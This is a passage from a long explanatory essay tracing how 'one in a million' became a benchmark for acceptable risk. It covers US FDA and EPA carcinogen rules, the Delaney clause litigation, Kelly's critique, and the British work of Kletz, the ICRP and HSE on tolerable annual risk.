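The EPA made the same argument about pesticides. If processing concentrated a pesticide residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the residue counted as a food additive and came under the Delaney clause. In 1988 the EPA decided that it could still permit such a residue if the risk was negligible, which generally meant no more than a 1 in a million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure (Los Angeles Times, 1993). According to GAO, the EPA estimated this risk conservatively, so the true risk was probably lower.

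In May 1989 the State of California, Public Citizen, a trade union federation and others asked EPA to revoke its permits for several carcinogenic pesticides. EPA revoked some and kept others under the *de minimis* exception (EPA 1996). The dispute over four of the permits it kept, for benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court ruled in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the Delaney clause left no room for the exception.

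The Supreme Court declined to intervene in 1993. At least 32 pesticides were at risk of a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who ran the EPA when it lost the case, complained that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones, much as the judges in Washington had feared for dyes. In 1996 Congress did change the law for pesticides, taking their residues out of the Delaney clause and requiring instead a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm.

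### The residue rule from 1987 to now

The FDA still had no final rule for the animal drugs that the figure was first used for. *Identifying and Regulating Carcinogens* (1987), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that opponents challenged the 1977 rule in court and that it went back to the agency, which proposed it again in 1979 and 1985. The FDA published the final version on 31 December 1987, ten weeks after the ruling on the dyes.

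That ruling may be why the FDA took care to separate the two arguments. The Delaney clause already had an exception for animal drugs that leave "no residue", and the *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule* explained that the agency was only defining those words, not asking for a *de minimis* exception. The rule defined "no residue" to include any residue that carried a lifetime risk of no more than about 1 in a million, so a drug could be detectable in meat and still meet the definition.

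The agency also reported a "clear consensus" that risks of about 1 in a million were insignificant, but less agreement about higher risks. Some commenters thought that 1 in 100,000 or even 1 in 10,000 might be insignificant too. One in a million was thus the highest risk that people agreed was too small to matter. They could accept that threshold without believing that a risk of 1 in 500,000 was dangerous.

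On 13 October 1995 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, answering questions from the EPA and the FDA, advised that "no residue" had its ordinary meaning, so the exception could not apply if an approved test detected a residue, however small the risk. The FDA proposed a correction more than six years later, received no comments, and dropped its definition of "no residue" in an amendment published on 23 December 2002.

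Suppose that a drug's residue reaches the 1 in a million level at 2 parts per billion, and that the approved test can confirm it down to 0.5 parts per billion. Meat with 1 part per billion would have passed under the 1987 definition but fails under the amended one, because the test detects the drug. The FDA expected most tests to be more sensitive than the risk calculation required, so the test's detection limit would usually determine whether meat passes. A company that develops an unusually sensitive test therefore faces a stricter standard than one whose test is barely sensitive enough. This is a smaller version of the old problem, in which better chemistry tightened a limit without new evidence of harm. The FDA expected the change to cost very little, though it noted that farmers might have to wait longer between an animal's last dose and its slaughter.

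This arrangement was still in the Code of Federal Regulations as of August 2026, so the 1 in a million figure now sets only the minimum sensitivity of the test. To avoid testing for every residue in every tissue, the FDA chooses one chemical, the "marker residue", and one tissue to test. If the marker is low enough in that tissue, the FDA can infer that the carcinogenic residues in the rest of the animal are within the 1 in a million level.

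A test that measures a marker is reliable only if the marker tracks the dangerous residues. In November 2023 the FDA revoked the approved test for carbadox, a drug for pigs, because it found that nobody had established how the marker related to the residues that might cause cancer. Without an approved test, a carcinogenic drug cannot qualify for the "no residue" exception, so the agency also proposed to withdraw its approval of carbadox.

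### The EPA's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million

Where the Delaney clause did not apply, the EPA had more freedom and mostly used a range of risks. The clearest case is Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. Under a 1986 manual, officials were to consider clean-ups that would bring the lifetime cancer risk to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The regulation that replaced it in 1990, the National Contingency Plan, moved the strict end of the range to 1 in a million.

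*The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly 1991, updated some years later) describes how the plan uses this range. Officials start from 1 in a million as a "point of departure" and may settle on a higher risk, up to 1 in 10,000, for reasons particular to the site or the clean-up method. In some circumstances they may exceed even that. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan explained that it has no single figure because fewer methods would qualify if every clean-up had to reach 1 in a million, leaving officials with fewer options to compare.

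The EPA's approach to toxic air pollution grew out of a 1987 D.C. Circuit decision about vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic. The Clean Air Act required an "ample margin of safety". Judge Robert Bork wrote that the agency must first decide what level of risk was safe, without considering cost, and could then consider cost and technology when deciding how much further to reduce the risk. The court suggested looking at the risks people accept in everyday life. That standard could allow fairly high risks, since an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident was then about 2 in 100.

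The EPA applied the two steps to benzene. In 1988 it proposed no further controls on several sources, including storage tanks and leaking equipment, because the controls would prevent few cancers for their cost. At plants that make by-products from coke, it estimated that the most exposed people had a lifetime cancer risk of about 6 in 1,000 and that emissions caused about three cancers a year. It proposed cutting the highest individual risk there to 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $1 million to $30 million a year.

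In its final benzene rule of 1989, the EPA turned this reasoning into general guidance. It would presume that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the person most exposed, and try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. Congress built on the rule when it rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990. Under the rewritten act, if a source of toxic air pollution still leaves the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, the EPA must reconsider whether to tighten its standard.

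Some local regulators were stricter. In the 1980s, the South Coast Air Quality Management District in southern California adopted a rule under which it refused a permit to any new project with an estimated risk above 1 in a million.

### What agencies did in 132 decisions

Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, reviewed 132 federal decisions about carcinogens to see which risks had led agencies to act. They recorded the estimated lifetime cancer risk to the most exposed person before regulation and, where agencies had estimated it, the number of cancers expected in the whole exposed population. Agencies always acted when the individual risk was above a certain level, whatever the cost, and never acted when it was below a second, lower level. Both levels fell as the expected number of cancers rose.

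| Expected cancers in the exposed population | Agencies never acted below | Agencies always acted above |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 1 in 10,000 | about 4 in 1,000 |
| Many, from exposure of the whole country | 1 in a million | about 3 in 10,000 |

Travis and colleagues examined 58 decisions, with exposed populations from 9,700 to 230 million, and found no strong link between the size of the population and the likelihood of regulation. People sometimes summarize their findings as showing that agencies were stricter when more people were exposed, but agencies responded to the expected number of cancers, which depends on the risk to each person as well as the number of people. When the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, it wrote that the risk to the most exposed people might by itself have justified action, but that the total number of cancers was too low.

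Between the two levels, agencies regulated when saving a life cost less than about $2 million, and otherwise did not. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) also conclude from the study that factors such as population and cost affected how agencies dealt with the smaller risks.

The table also helps explain why one in a million suited the FDA better than it suited Superfund. Nearly everyone eats meat, so a small risk from a residue could add up to several cancers a year across the country. A waste site usually affects a limited area, and Travis and colleagues concluded that agencies' past practice implied a cut-off of about 1 in 10,000 for most such sites.

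Several things limit how far one can rely on the pattern. Only six of the decisions behind the table came before 1980, so it largely describes the Reagan administration, and every decision to leave alone a risk in the lowest zone came after 1983. Before 1980, according to the study, people generally agreed on a cut-off of 1 in a million whatever the size of the population. Almost a third of the estimates of population risk were made by multiplying the highest individual risk by the number of people exposed, which exaggerates the total. Agencies also sometimes left a risk alone without judging it acceptable. One declined to tighten the rules on arsenic from zinc smelters, for example, when the smelters already had the best available controls and stricter rules might have closed them.

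Travis and Holly Hattemer-Frey (1988) examined the risk that remained after agencies had regulated 36 carcinogens. For about 30 per cent of them, someone exposed at the legal maximum for 70 years could still have a lifetime risk above 1 in 10,000. Federal agencies had clearly not followed the view of some environmental groups and state regulators that every risk above 1 in a million was significant and needed reducing at any cost.

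### Kelly's argument that a screening level became a limit

Kathryn Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked in 1991 where the figure came from. She telephoned the EPA, the FDA, the White House, Greenpeace and many others, and nobody could point her to a document. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another assumed that one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase".

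She traced the figure to the FDA's residue rule. There, she argued, one in a million was a screening level, a risk so close to zero that regulators need not consider it further. Other agencies adopted the number but treated it as the most risk that anyone should accept. She compared this to deciding that a car moving at one mile an hour is effectively standing still, and then making one mile an hour the speed limit on the motorway. Governments and companies had spent or committed billions of dollars to reach one in a million, she argued, and at waste sites the benefits would rarely exceed the costs.

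The record supports Kelly's central point. The FDA chose a risk that nearly everyone agreed was insignificant. It made no finding that a somewhat higher risk was unacceptable, so it is a misreading to cite the FDA as showing that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is intolerable. When the agency tried to exempt the two dyes, it again used the figure as a level below which it could disregard a risk. The Superfund plan explicitly makes 1 in a million the starting point for officials. Under a New Jersey policy on waste incinerators, which Kelly quotes with approval, risks below 1 in a million are treated as negligible, risks above 1 in 10,000 are treated as unacceptable, and those in between are judged case by case.

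Several of Kelly's supporting claims are weaker. From 1987 to 2002 the figure was a limit for carcinogenic animal drugs, not just a screening level, because a residue above that level barred approval and one below it did not. Kelly says that the FDA expressly warned against reading its figure as an acceptable level of residue, but she cites the 1973 notice, which discussed a risk of 1 in 100 million. She also says that the rule drew only two comments and "virtually no public debate". According to the FDA, however, many people had commented on the 1973 proposal, and outside suggestions for the permitted risk differed by a factor of 5,000.

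Kelly wrote that the EPA had never used 1 in a million as a single criterion of acceptable risk in its regulations or guidance. That fits Superfund, but the agency came close to doing so in its 1988 pesticide policy, under which it generally used that one number to decide which carcinogens could stay in processed food. She also thought that regulators had not applied the figure to air pollution, but South Coast regulators had done so in their permit rule, which set the sort of ceiling she objected to. It is unclear whether they had misunderstood the FDA or simply wanted a strict limit. Officials may understand a number's purpose without knowing where it came from, and Kelly's evidence for a mistake is mainly a former FDA lawyer's opinion that people repeated the figure until it looked like firm policy.

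She also used Travis and colleagues' study selectively. She took from it that the real level of acceptable risk in federal decisions was about 1 in 10,000, but that was their cut-off when few cancers were expected. For exposures of the whole country, the cut-off they found was 1 in a million, the number she was calling a myth.

Kelly thought that the people exposed to a risk, or their health officials, should judge whether it was acceptable. In 2023 Finkel and Johnson surveyed members of the public for a similar judgment about an imaginary consumer product that might cause a rare, incurable and rapidly fatal disease. They asked each person what probability of dying from it they would consider "effectively zero". Shrader-Frechette (2024), in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes*, writes that the answers support the standard one-in-a-million level for *de minimis*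 risk.

She then raises doubts about the same survey. The researchers gave respondents a short lesson in probability and tested them on four elementary questions. About 30 per cent got none right, and only 27 per cent got three or four. People who struggle with such questions may not mean anything precise by 1 in a million, and the answers varied widely. The respondents were also younger and better educated than Americans overall, so a more typical sample might have scored even lower.

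Shrader-Frechette's other main objection is that people face many risks at once. The survey mentioned that many small hazards could add up, but not how many there are. She cites an estimate that the typical American's body contains about 1,800 toxic chemicals. If each carried a separate risk of 1 in a million, the total would be about 1 in 560, and people who knew that might give a much smaller number for the next one.

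Even taken at face value, the survey addresses a narrower question than the one Kelly raised. Respondents said which risk of death they would treat as nothing, so their answers support one in a million as a level below which regulators can ignore a risk. The answers cannot show that respondents would refuse a risk ten times higher. A survey from 2023 also cannot explain a choice that the FDA made in 1977, although it does suggest that the agency's guess about what people would consider insignificant was close.

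## How an annual one-in-a-million figure arose in Britain and abroad, 1967 to 1983

The FDA's lifetime figure started from animal tests, but the annual figure that HSE later adopted started from death statistics. From the late 1960s, engineers in the chemical and nuclear industries compared how often people die from floods, lightning, car crashes and other causes, and used the results to decide how much risk a factory or reactor could add. The levels proposed were close to one in a million a year, but they differed. A chemical industry safety adviser proposed a tenth of that, an international radiation commission gave a range starting at one in a million, and British nuclear inspectors used 2 in a million.

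### Starr's reading of the death statistics

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure what society was willing to give up for safety. He assumed that society had found acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it caused, through trial and error and later correction. If so, an analyst can infer which risks people accept from the risks they have tolerated, without asking them. Economists call this evidence revealed preference.

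Starr separated voluntary risks, such as skiing, from involuntary ones. According to the consultancy paper *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, he measured both in deaths per person per hour of exposure and compared them with the average yearly benefit to each person involved. British engineers later used his yearly figures for natural hazards. Bulloch's *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk Criteria for Chemical Processes*, written at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in the 1970s, takes three of them from Starr: 1.7 deaths per million people a year from earthquakes in California, and 2.2 per million each from floods in the United States and tornadoes in the Midwest.

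The same numbers appear in other tables. A lecture slide, *Risk Comparisons for Involuntary Risks*, reproduces a 1980 list by Dinman that gives 1 in 588,000 for Californian earthquakes and 1 in 455,000 for floods. These are the reciprocals of Starr's figures, so agreement between such tables adds little evidence.

Starr's assumption about trial and error is open to doubt. People may put up with a risk because nobody has measured it or because they have no say in it. Starr warned that authorities or dogma may lead the public to accept involuntary risks, in which case the death statistics partly reflect what people were told to accept.

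### Kletz's targets for chemical plants

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at ICI, turned these comparisons into targets. He explained them in a 1980 article that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reprinted as *Benefits and risks*. He wrote that companies had in the past spent freely to remove any hazard that an accident exposed, and ignored the rest. Sometimes they had avoided looking too closely for fear of finding more hazards they would have to remove.

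Bulloch used ICI's own records to calculate what its past safety measures had cost for each life they could be expected to save. The values ranged from tens of thousands of pounds to hundreds of millions, so a pound spent on the cheapest measures had bought about ten thousand times as much safety as a pound spent on the most expensive.

British law required employers to weigh each risk against the trouble of removing it. This meant putting a price on a life, and Kletz thought no price was generally accepted, so British industry mostly set targets instead. For workers, Kletz counted deaths per 100 million hours of work, which is roughly the combined working lives of 1,000 people. The British chemical industry's rate was about 4. Half of that came from accidents that could happen anywhere, such as falls on the stairs, which left 2 for fires, explosions and poisonous gas. Since a typical plant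 had about five such hazards, he allowed 0.4 for each. For someone working 2,000 hours a year, that is an annual risk of 8 in a million.

Bulloch shows how an engineer would use a target like this. In an imaginary plant, too much chlorine in a gas mixture causes a detonation about once every 14 years, or 0.071 times a year. Each of four operators covers a quarter of the shifts and spends a sixth of each shift near the reactor, and 1 in 20 detonations would kill an operator standing there. The yearly risk to one operator is

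0.071 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/20 ≈ 0.00015

or about 1 in 6,800. This works out at 6.8 deaths per 100 million hours, well above ICI's target. A better protective system costing £2,000 would cut the risk fifteenfold, to about 1 in 100,000 a year.

Kletz wanted a much lower figure for people living near a plant because, unlike its workers, they don't choose to be involved with it and may get nothing from it. He pointed out that not everyone who lives near an airport wants to fly. He took from Starr the observation that people accept voluntary risks of 1 in 100,000 a year or more, but accept involuntary risks without complaint only when these are about 1 in 10 million or less. His own table included higher involuntary risks, including Starr's figures for floods and earthquakes. He concluded that people accept a risk of about 1 in a million a year from natural disasters and 1 in 10 million from man-made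 hazards other than road traffic.

Kletz set his target for risk to the public at the second of these levels. Under it, if an industrial activity exposed the people around it to an average risk below 1 in 10 million a year, the company should accept that risk, at least in the short term, and spend nothing on reducing it. Using natural disasters to justify a limit of one in a million for industry leaves out the tenfold margin that Kletz added for man-made hazards. Because his target was an average, it could hide a higher risk to the people living closest to the plant.

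Kletz knew that a risk target suitable for one person could be wrong for a whole country, and he used trousers as an example. If belts and braces each break about once in ten years, a man who wears both will lose his trousers only once in 36,500 years, which is an acceptable risk for him. If all 25 million men in Britain wore both, 685 of them would lose their trousers every year, which Kletz called unacceptable to the nation.

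### The radiation commission's range

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends limits on radiation doses, which a number of countries have written into law. In its 1977 recommendations, Publication 26, the ICRP considered how many deaths those limits would allow. For workers, it compared the risk from radiation with the risk in occupations known for high safety standards, where no more than about 1 worker in 10,000 died from the job each year.

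For the public, the ICRP looked for risks that people can do little to change but governments can regulate, such as those of public transport. Public transport is a better comparison than floods or lightning because its operators could make it safer. The ICRP concluded that the fatal risks the public accepts are about ten times lower than those workers accept, and that a risk between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year would be "likely to be acceptable to any individual member of the public".

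The top of the range, 1 in 100,000, is a tenth of 1 in 10,000. The ICRP did not explain how it arrived at the bottom, one in a million. It referred to a review of everyday risks but gave no death rates for public transport alongside its conclusion, so a reader cannot check whether those rates support the figure.

The ICRP then converted the range into doses, assuming that each sievert of radiation gives a person about a 1 in 100 chance of a fatal cancer or serious inherited harm. On that assumption, a dose of 1 millisievert (a thousandth of a sievert) every year would carry an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. But the ICRP left its limit for members of the public at 5 millisieverts a year, which would carry an annual risk of 1 in 20,000. It expected cautious planning to keep average doses below 0.5 millisieverts, and it thought hardly anyone would receive the full 5 millisieverts year after year.

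The ICRP's limit therefore allowed a risk about fifty times higher than one in a million in any one year. The limits had already been in force for more than twenty years, so the commission was checking an existing rule against accident statistics more than deriving a new one. The check also depended on how dangerous scientists then believed radiation to be. HSE's later estimate of the cancer risk, 5 in 100,000 per millisievert, is about five times higher, so even 1 millisievert a year would carry a risk above the range that the ICRP had called acceptable.

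### HSE's refusal to name a level

HSE at first declined to set any general figure. The October 1980 issue of the IAEA's *Bulletin*, which carried Kletz's article, also contained *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* by Dunster, HSE's deputy director general and a member of the ICRP. Dunster accepted that some risks are too high in any circumstances. He argued that whether a lower risk is acceptable depends on the benefits it brings and on how easily someone could reduce it: "No risk which is easily reducible can be described as acceptable." He therefore saw "no possibility of establishing any general acceptable level of risk".

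A single acceptable level of risk does not fit the "reasonably practicable" test in British law. Suppose two plants each expose their neighbours to a risk of 1 in a million a year. If one could halve its risk by fitting a cheap valve and the other only by rebuilding, the law requires more of the first, whereas a single acceptable level would treat them alike.

HSE had recently decided a large case in this way. After questions at a public inquiry, it commissioned a study of the refineries, gas terminal and other plants at Canvey Island in the Thames Estuary, and published the results in 1978. The study estimated the risk that a major accident would kill a person living nearby.

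| Plants at Canvey Island | Annual risk of death as first assessed | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 530 in a million | 130 in a million |
| Existing and proposed | 920 in a million | 140 in a million |

HSE judged that the first set of risks had to be reduced. Once it had identified the improvements, it saw no reason to advise against the new plants, although the remaining risk was 1,400 times Kletz's target. Kletz replied that many people thought the study had exaggerated the risks, and Dunster acknowledged that the estimates might be up to ten times too high. If they were ten times too high, the risk HSE accepted was still 140 times Kletz's target.

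Dunster did report one set of numbers, for nuclear plants only. In 1979 HSE's nuclear inspectors had introduced an "Assessment Reference Level", a risk so low that a detailed study of how to reduce it further would probably not be worth the effort. The level was about 50 in a million a year for workers exposed to radiation, 2 in a million for the members of the public most exposed to radioactive waste, and 0.5 to 5 in a million for accidental releases.

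The reference level was meant to direct inspectors' time to the risks that mattered. Dunster insisted that it was not a limit, and operators still had to make any easy and obvious improvement when a risk fell below it. It is the closest forerunner, in both size and purpose, of the "broadly acceptable" level that HSE adopted for industry in general. HSE also lists Dunster as a member of the working group behind its guide to nuclear risk, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that the later figure grew out of the reference level.

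Nuclear inspectors were therefore working to much lower levels of risk than HSE had accepted at Canvey Island. Dunster defended the difference only as "expedient but not necessarily right". He wrote that the public was more anxious about nuclear power, and that society does not demand that saving lives always come before reducing anxiety.

In 1983 a study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, set two levels of annual risk, one unacceptable and the other negligible. Dunster had already accepted that some level was too high, and the inspectors already used a lower level. But "negligible" is a stronger word than any Dunster used, because nobody has to reduce a negligible risk, even when it is easy. An Open University course text that describes the same arrangement leaves society as a whole to decide what is tolerable, with no privileged say for any group, which would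 include scientists.

The yearly figures before 1983 differ in size and in what they were for:

| Source | Annual risk of death | What the figure described |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's data on floods, tornadoes and earthquakes | about 2 in a million | What nature does to people in the regions concerned |
| Kletz | 1 in 10 million | An average risk from industry on which a company need spend nothing for now |
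| ICRP | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | A radiation risk likely to be acceptable to the public |
| Nuclear inspectors, reported by Dunster | 2 in a million | A risk to the most exposed group that needed no detailed review |

### Whether ignoring lightning means accepting a factory

Kletz's best example was lightning, which kills about 1 person in 10 million a year in Britain. Nobody agrees to the risk or gains anything from it, and hardly anyone demands that the government do more about it. It seems odd to disregard a risk that brings no benefit but object to an equal risk from a factory that provides jobs and useful goods.

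But nobody chooses to impose the risk of lightning, so there is nobody to refuse. A factory's owner does choose to impose a risk, usually profits from it and could often pay to reduce it. The think-tank essay *Risky Business* treats such risks as a question of rights, in which one person's claim to clean air conflicts with another's claim to pollute it. The size of the risk does not settle such a dispute, just as a company may not take a penny from each of its neighbours on the grounds that none of them would miss it.

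People also react differently to the two kinds of risk. In Kletz's table, the transport of oil and chemicals kills about 1 person in 50 million a year in Britain, a fifth of the figure for lightning. Yet Bulloch observed that each death in a petrol tanker fire received as much press coverage as about a thousand ordinary road deaths. Britain's parliamentary science office, POST, likewise found in *Safety in Numbers?* (1996) that people accept risks more readily when they choose them or think of them as natural. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people about some 90 activities and technologies. According to the article *Determining Risks with Statistics*, respondents saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable and unfairly distributed, but had few such complaints about cars, which kill far more people. Starr's method is meant to infer what people accept from how they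 behave, so this behaviour counts against treating lightning and factories alike.

Comparisons with everyday activities have the same difficulty. A list by Wilson, reproduced in *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million*, includes smoking 1.4 cigarettes, cycling 10 miles and driving 300 miles. These examples vividly illustrate the size of the number, but the driver wants to get somewhere and can stay at home if the trip isn't worth the risk, while a factory's neighbour may have to move house to avoid the factory's risk.

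The ICRP gave three reasons why people accept everyday risks: they want the benefit, reducing the risk would cost too much, or they judge it negligible. Only the third depends solely on the size of the risk. The example of lightning therefore applies to a factory only if people ignore lightning because they judge the risk negligible, rather than because they can do little more about it, and death statistics can't show which reason is correct.

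The limit also depends on which risks are chosen for comparison. In Kletz's table, the involuntary risks run from cosmic rays from exploding stars, at as little as 1 in 100 billion a year, to influenza, at 1 in 5,000, a range of up to twenty millionfold. *Technological Risk Versus Natural Catastrophe* (Libby, 1971) compared deaths from the electrical industry with deaths from meteors and exploding stars. Almost any factory would fail a limit based on exploding stars and pass one based on influenza. Kletz's rule was to keep the hazards that provoke little protest, so he set aside influenza and leukaemia, which people press for action against. But a lack of protest may mean that people don't know about a risk or have no means of fighting it.

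A new risk also adds to the natural ones. The ICRP made this point about radiation. It saw no reason why differences in natural radiation from place to place should change the acceptable level of man-made exposure, "any more than differences in other natural risks should do".

Kletz had a good answer to part of this. He partly agreed that nobody should deliberately accept a risk to other people. But a company cannot deal with every hazard at once, and one that refuses to rank them will still leave some until later, for worse reasons. His targets were more about priorities than principles, and he had set the public target well below the risks that people choose for themselves. A common scale also lets people discuss a particular hazard in more specific terms than "high" and "low".

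That argument justifies using the figure to decide what to fix first. It does not show that the neighbours have agreed to the risks at the bottom of the list, and lowering a risk is no substitute for their agreement. It also does not justify ignoring cheap improvements, which is why the nuclear inspectors still required operators to make them. Kletz claimed little more than that the figure helps set priorities, since he said that companies should accept the remaining risk "at least in the short term". A regulator who uses the same comparisons to call a risk permanently acceptable must also address who benefits from the risk and who decided to accept it.

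Comparing ways of providing the same benefit answers some of these objections. Dunster compared estimates of the deaths caused by generating the same amount of electricity from coal, oil and nuclear power, and thought that nuclear was probably the safest and coal the most dangerous. Someone who wants the electricity has to accept one of these risks, which isn't true of lightning. Harwood and Khouaja use both tests in *Basis for Regulatory Requirements for Design and Safety Analysis*, a recent conference paper on new reactors. They say the risk should be comparable to the risks the public normally faces, and lower than the risk from other ways of generating power. The second test doesn't address whether the people living near the power station are the ones who want its electricity.

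### No documented link to the FDA

Nothing in their reasoning suggests that the FDA or the ICRP borrowed from the other, although the FDA put one in a million into its residue rule in 1977, the year of the ICRP's recommendations. The ICRP worked from deaths at work and on public transport, and Kletz from natural disasters and other risks that people do nothing to reduce. Neither needed the FDA's calculation for carcinogens. Even Kletz's target of 1 in 10 million a year comes to about 7 in a million over 70 years, which is looser than the FDA's lifetime limit.

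American cancer research did reach Kletz's table through four estimates that Kletz credits to "Hutt", for saccharin, peanut butter, medical X-rays and sharing a room with a smoker. Hutt is probably Peter Barton Hutt, who, according to Rodricks, proposed the FDA's figure. The peanut butter estimate is a risk of 4 in 100,000 a year from eating four tablespoons a day, or about one in a million for every 40 tablespoons. Wilson's list gives the same amount.

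However, all four estimates are in Kletz's column of voluntary risks, and he based his public target on the involuntary ones. The estimates show that he used American figures for cancer, but not that he took a threshold from the FDA. Unless a document is found that connects his target to the FDA's threshold, the most likely explanation is that people working on different problems arrived separately at the same round number.

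## How HSE made one in a million a year the broadly acceptable level, 1987 to today

In 1980 HSE's deputy director general, John Dunster, saw no possibility of setting a general acceptable level of risk. A public inquiry began to change that, and in 1988 HSE published figures for the risks it would tolerate from nuclear power stations. By 2001 one in a million a year was its guideline for every industry it regulated.

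### Layfield's recommendation

Sir Frank Layfield chaired the inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. In his report, dated 1986, he recommended that HSE "formulate and publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from such stations. He thought the evaluation of risk should be based on public opinion, and that people had too little information to understand how the regulator judged nuclear safety. As a first step, he wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to.

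HSE called this attitude new. Until then, people had tended to let experts judge the size of industrial risks. Many experts thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for the public, and some said openly that discussing them would only provoke objections to things that did not bother anyone. HSE answered that many people were bothered, and increasingly so. It published its guide in February 1988, invited comments and printed all of them that November. The 1992 revision followed a second inquiry, into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

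Layfield's word "tolerable" made it easier for HSE to name figures. In HSE's usage, someone who accepts a risk takes it pretty well as it is, whereas someone who tolerates a risk still expects the operator to keep reducing it. HSE could therefore publish an upper limit without claiming that risks below it were acceptable, a claim Dunster had rejected. It used "acceptable" only for the lowest risks, which it called "broadly acceptable".

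### The four levels and HSE's reasons for them

The 1992 edition gives four figures for one person's risk of death.

| Annual risk | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any substantial group of workers should bear for much of their working lives |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station |
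| 1 in 1,000,000 | The broadly acceptable level |

HSE based the limit for workers on the risks that workers already ran. Roofers, coalface miners and offshore oil workers faced a risk of death near 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. As with Chauncey Starr's method, the weakness is that miners may have put up with the risk because they couldn't find other work.

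HSE said it "seems clear" that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower than for workers. Workers know about the risks they run and have some choice, whereas a plant's neighbours have none, and some are especially vulnerable. These differences justify a lower limit for the public but don't explain the factor of ten, which the radiation commission ICRP had also used in 1977. HSE added that 1 in 10,000 was, "as it happens", the average person's yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

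The new limits were stricter than the radiation limits then in law. HSE estimated that each millisievert of radiation would cause 5 deaths per 100,000 people exposed. At that rate, the legal maximum of 5 millisieverts a year for the public meant a risk of 1 in 4,000, and the maximum of 50 millisieverts for workers meant 1 in 400. Scientists had recently raised their estimates of the danger from radiation, and interim guidance now limited workers to 20 millisieverts a year, or 1 in 1,000. The departments that authorised radioactive discharges worked to a long-term average of 1 millisievert a year for the public, or 1 in 20,000.

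HSE defined the broadly acceptable level as the risk below which it would not be reasonable to consider improvements that cost anything, as long as existing precautions stayed in place. It suggested that this level "might be taken to be" a 1 in a million chance per year of death from any one cause.

HSE gave two reasons for treating a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The first reason was that it adds very little to the ordinary risks of life. A man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, so an extra 1 in a million raised that chance by about 0.1 per cent. For a man of 60, whose chance was 1 in 65, the increase was below 0.01 per cent. The second reason was that such a risk does not worry people or change how they behave, as long as it brings some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. HSE compared it to the risk of electrocution at home, which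 killed about 40 people a year.

The first reason does not explain why HSE chose one in a million. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would raise the young man's chance of dying by about 1 per cent, and HSE did not explain why that is too much when the 0.1 per cent increase from a one-in-a-million risk is small enough. The second reason is more specific, but the electrocution figure is a national average, while HSE applies its levels to the people most exposed.

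The Royal Society's study group had called its lower level "negligible" in 1983. HSE considered a risk truly negligible, compared with the others people run, only at a lower level, which it made the bottom of the broadly acceptable region.

### Barnes's stricter figures

HSE wrote that the 1992 edition took account of the public comments and both inquiries. It answered one critic by name, Michael Barnes QC, who had held the Hinkley Point inquiry and examined the 1988 document closely. By HSE's account, he broadly accepted the document as clear and accurate but proposed two stricter figures.

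Barnes wanted the limit for members of the public to be 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000. HSE replied that he had in effect said what would make the Hinkley Point proposal acceptable to him, which was different from setting a limit for every industrial plant in the country. It kept its general limit and adopted his figure as a "benchmark" for new nuclear stations, meaning a level that new plants should generally meet but old ones need not. HSE chose this level because a new station could broadly achieve it and inspectors could measure it, so the benchmark reflects what is feasible more than what people living nearby will accept.

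Even so, HSE did not expect every neighbour of a nuclear plant to be below the benchmark. It thought the combined risk from normal operation and accidents would be at or near 1 in a million a year for most people nearby. The risk might be close to 1 in 100,000 for some and a little above that for "a handful".

Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE considered this useful as a check for managers but unsuitable as a regulatory standard, because the average depends on who is counted. A company could lower it by including staff who never work with radiation.

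### What "reasonably practicable" means in law

At every level below the upper limits, an operator must reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 imposes this duty, but the usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would cost too much. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had to consider the roadways that needed support and weigh the risk there against the cost of removing it.

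Lord Justice Asquith described a computation that weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer is excused only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE in 2014, still relies on this passage in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024).

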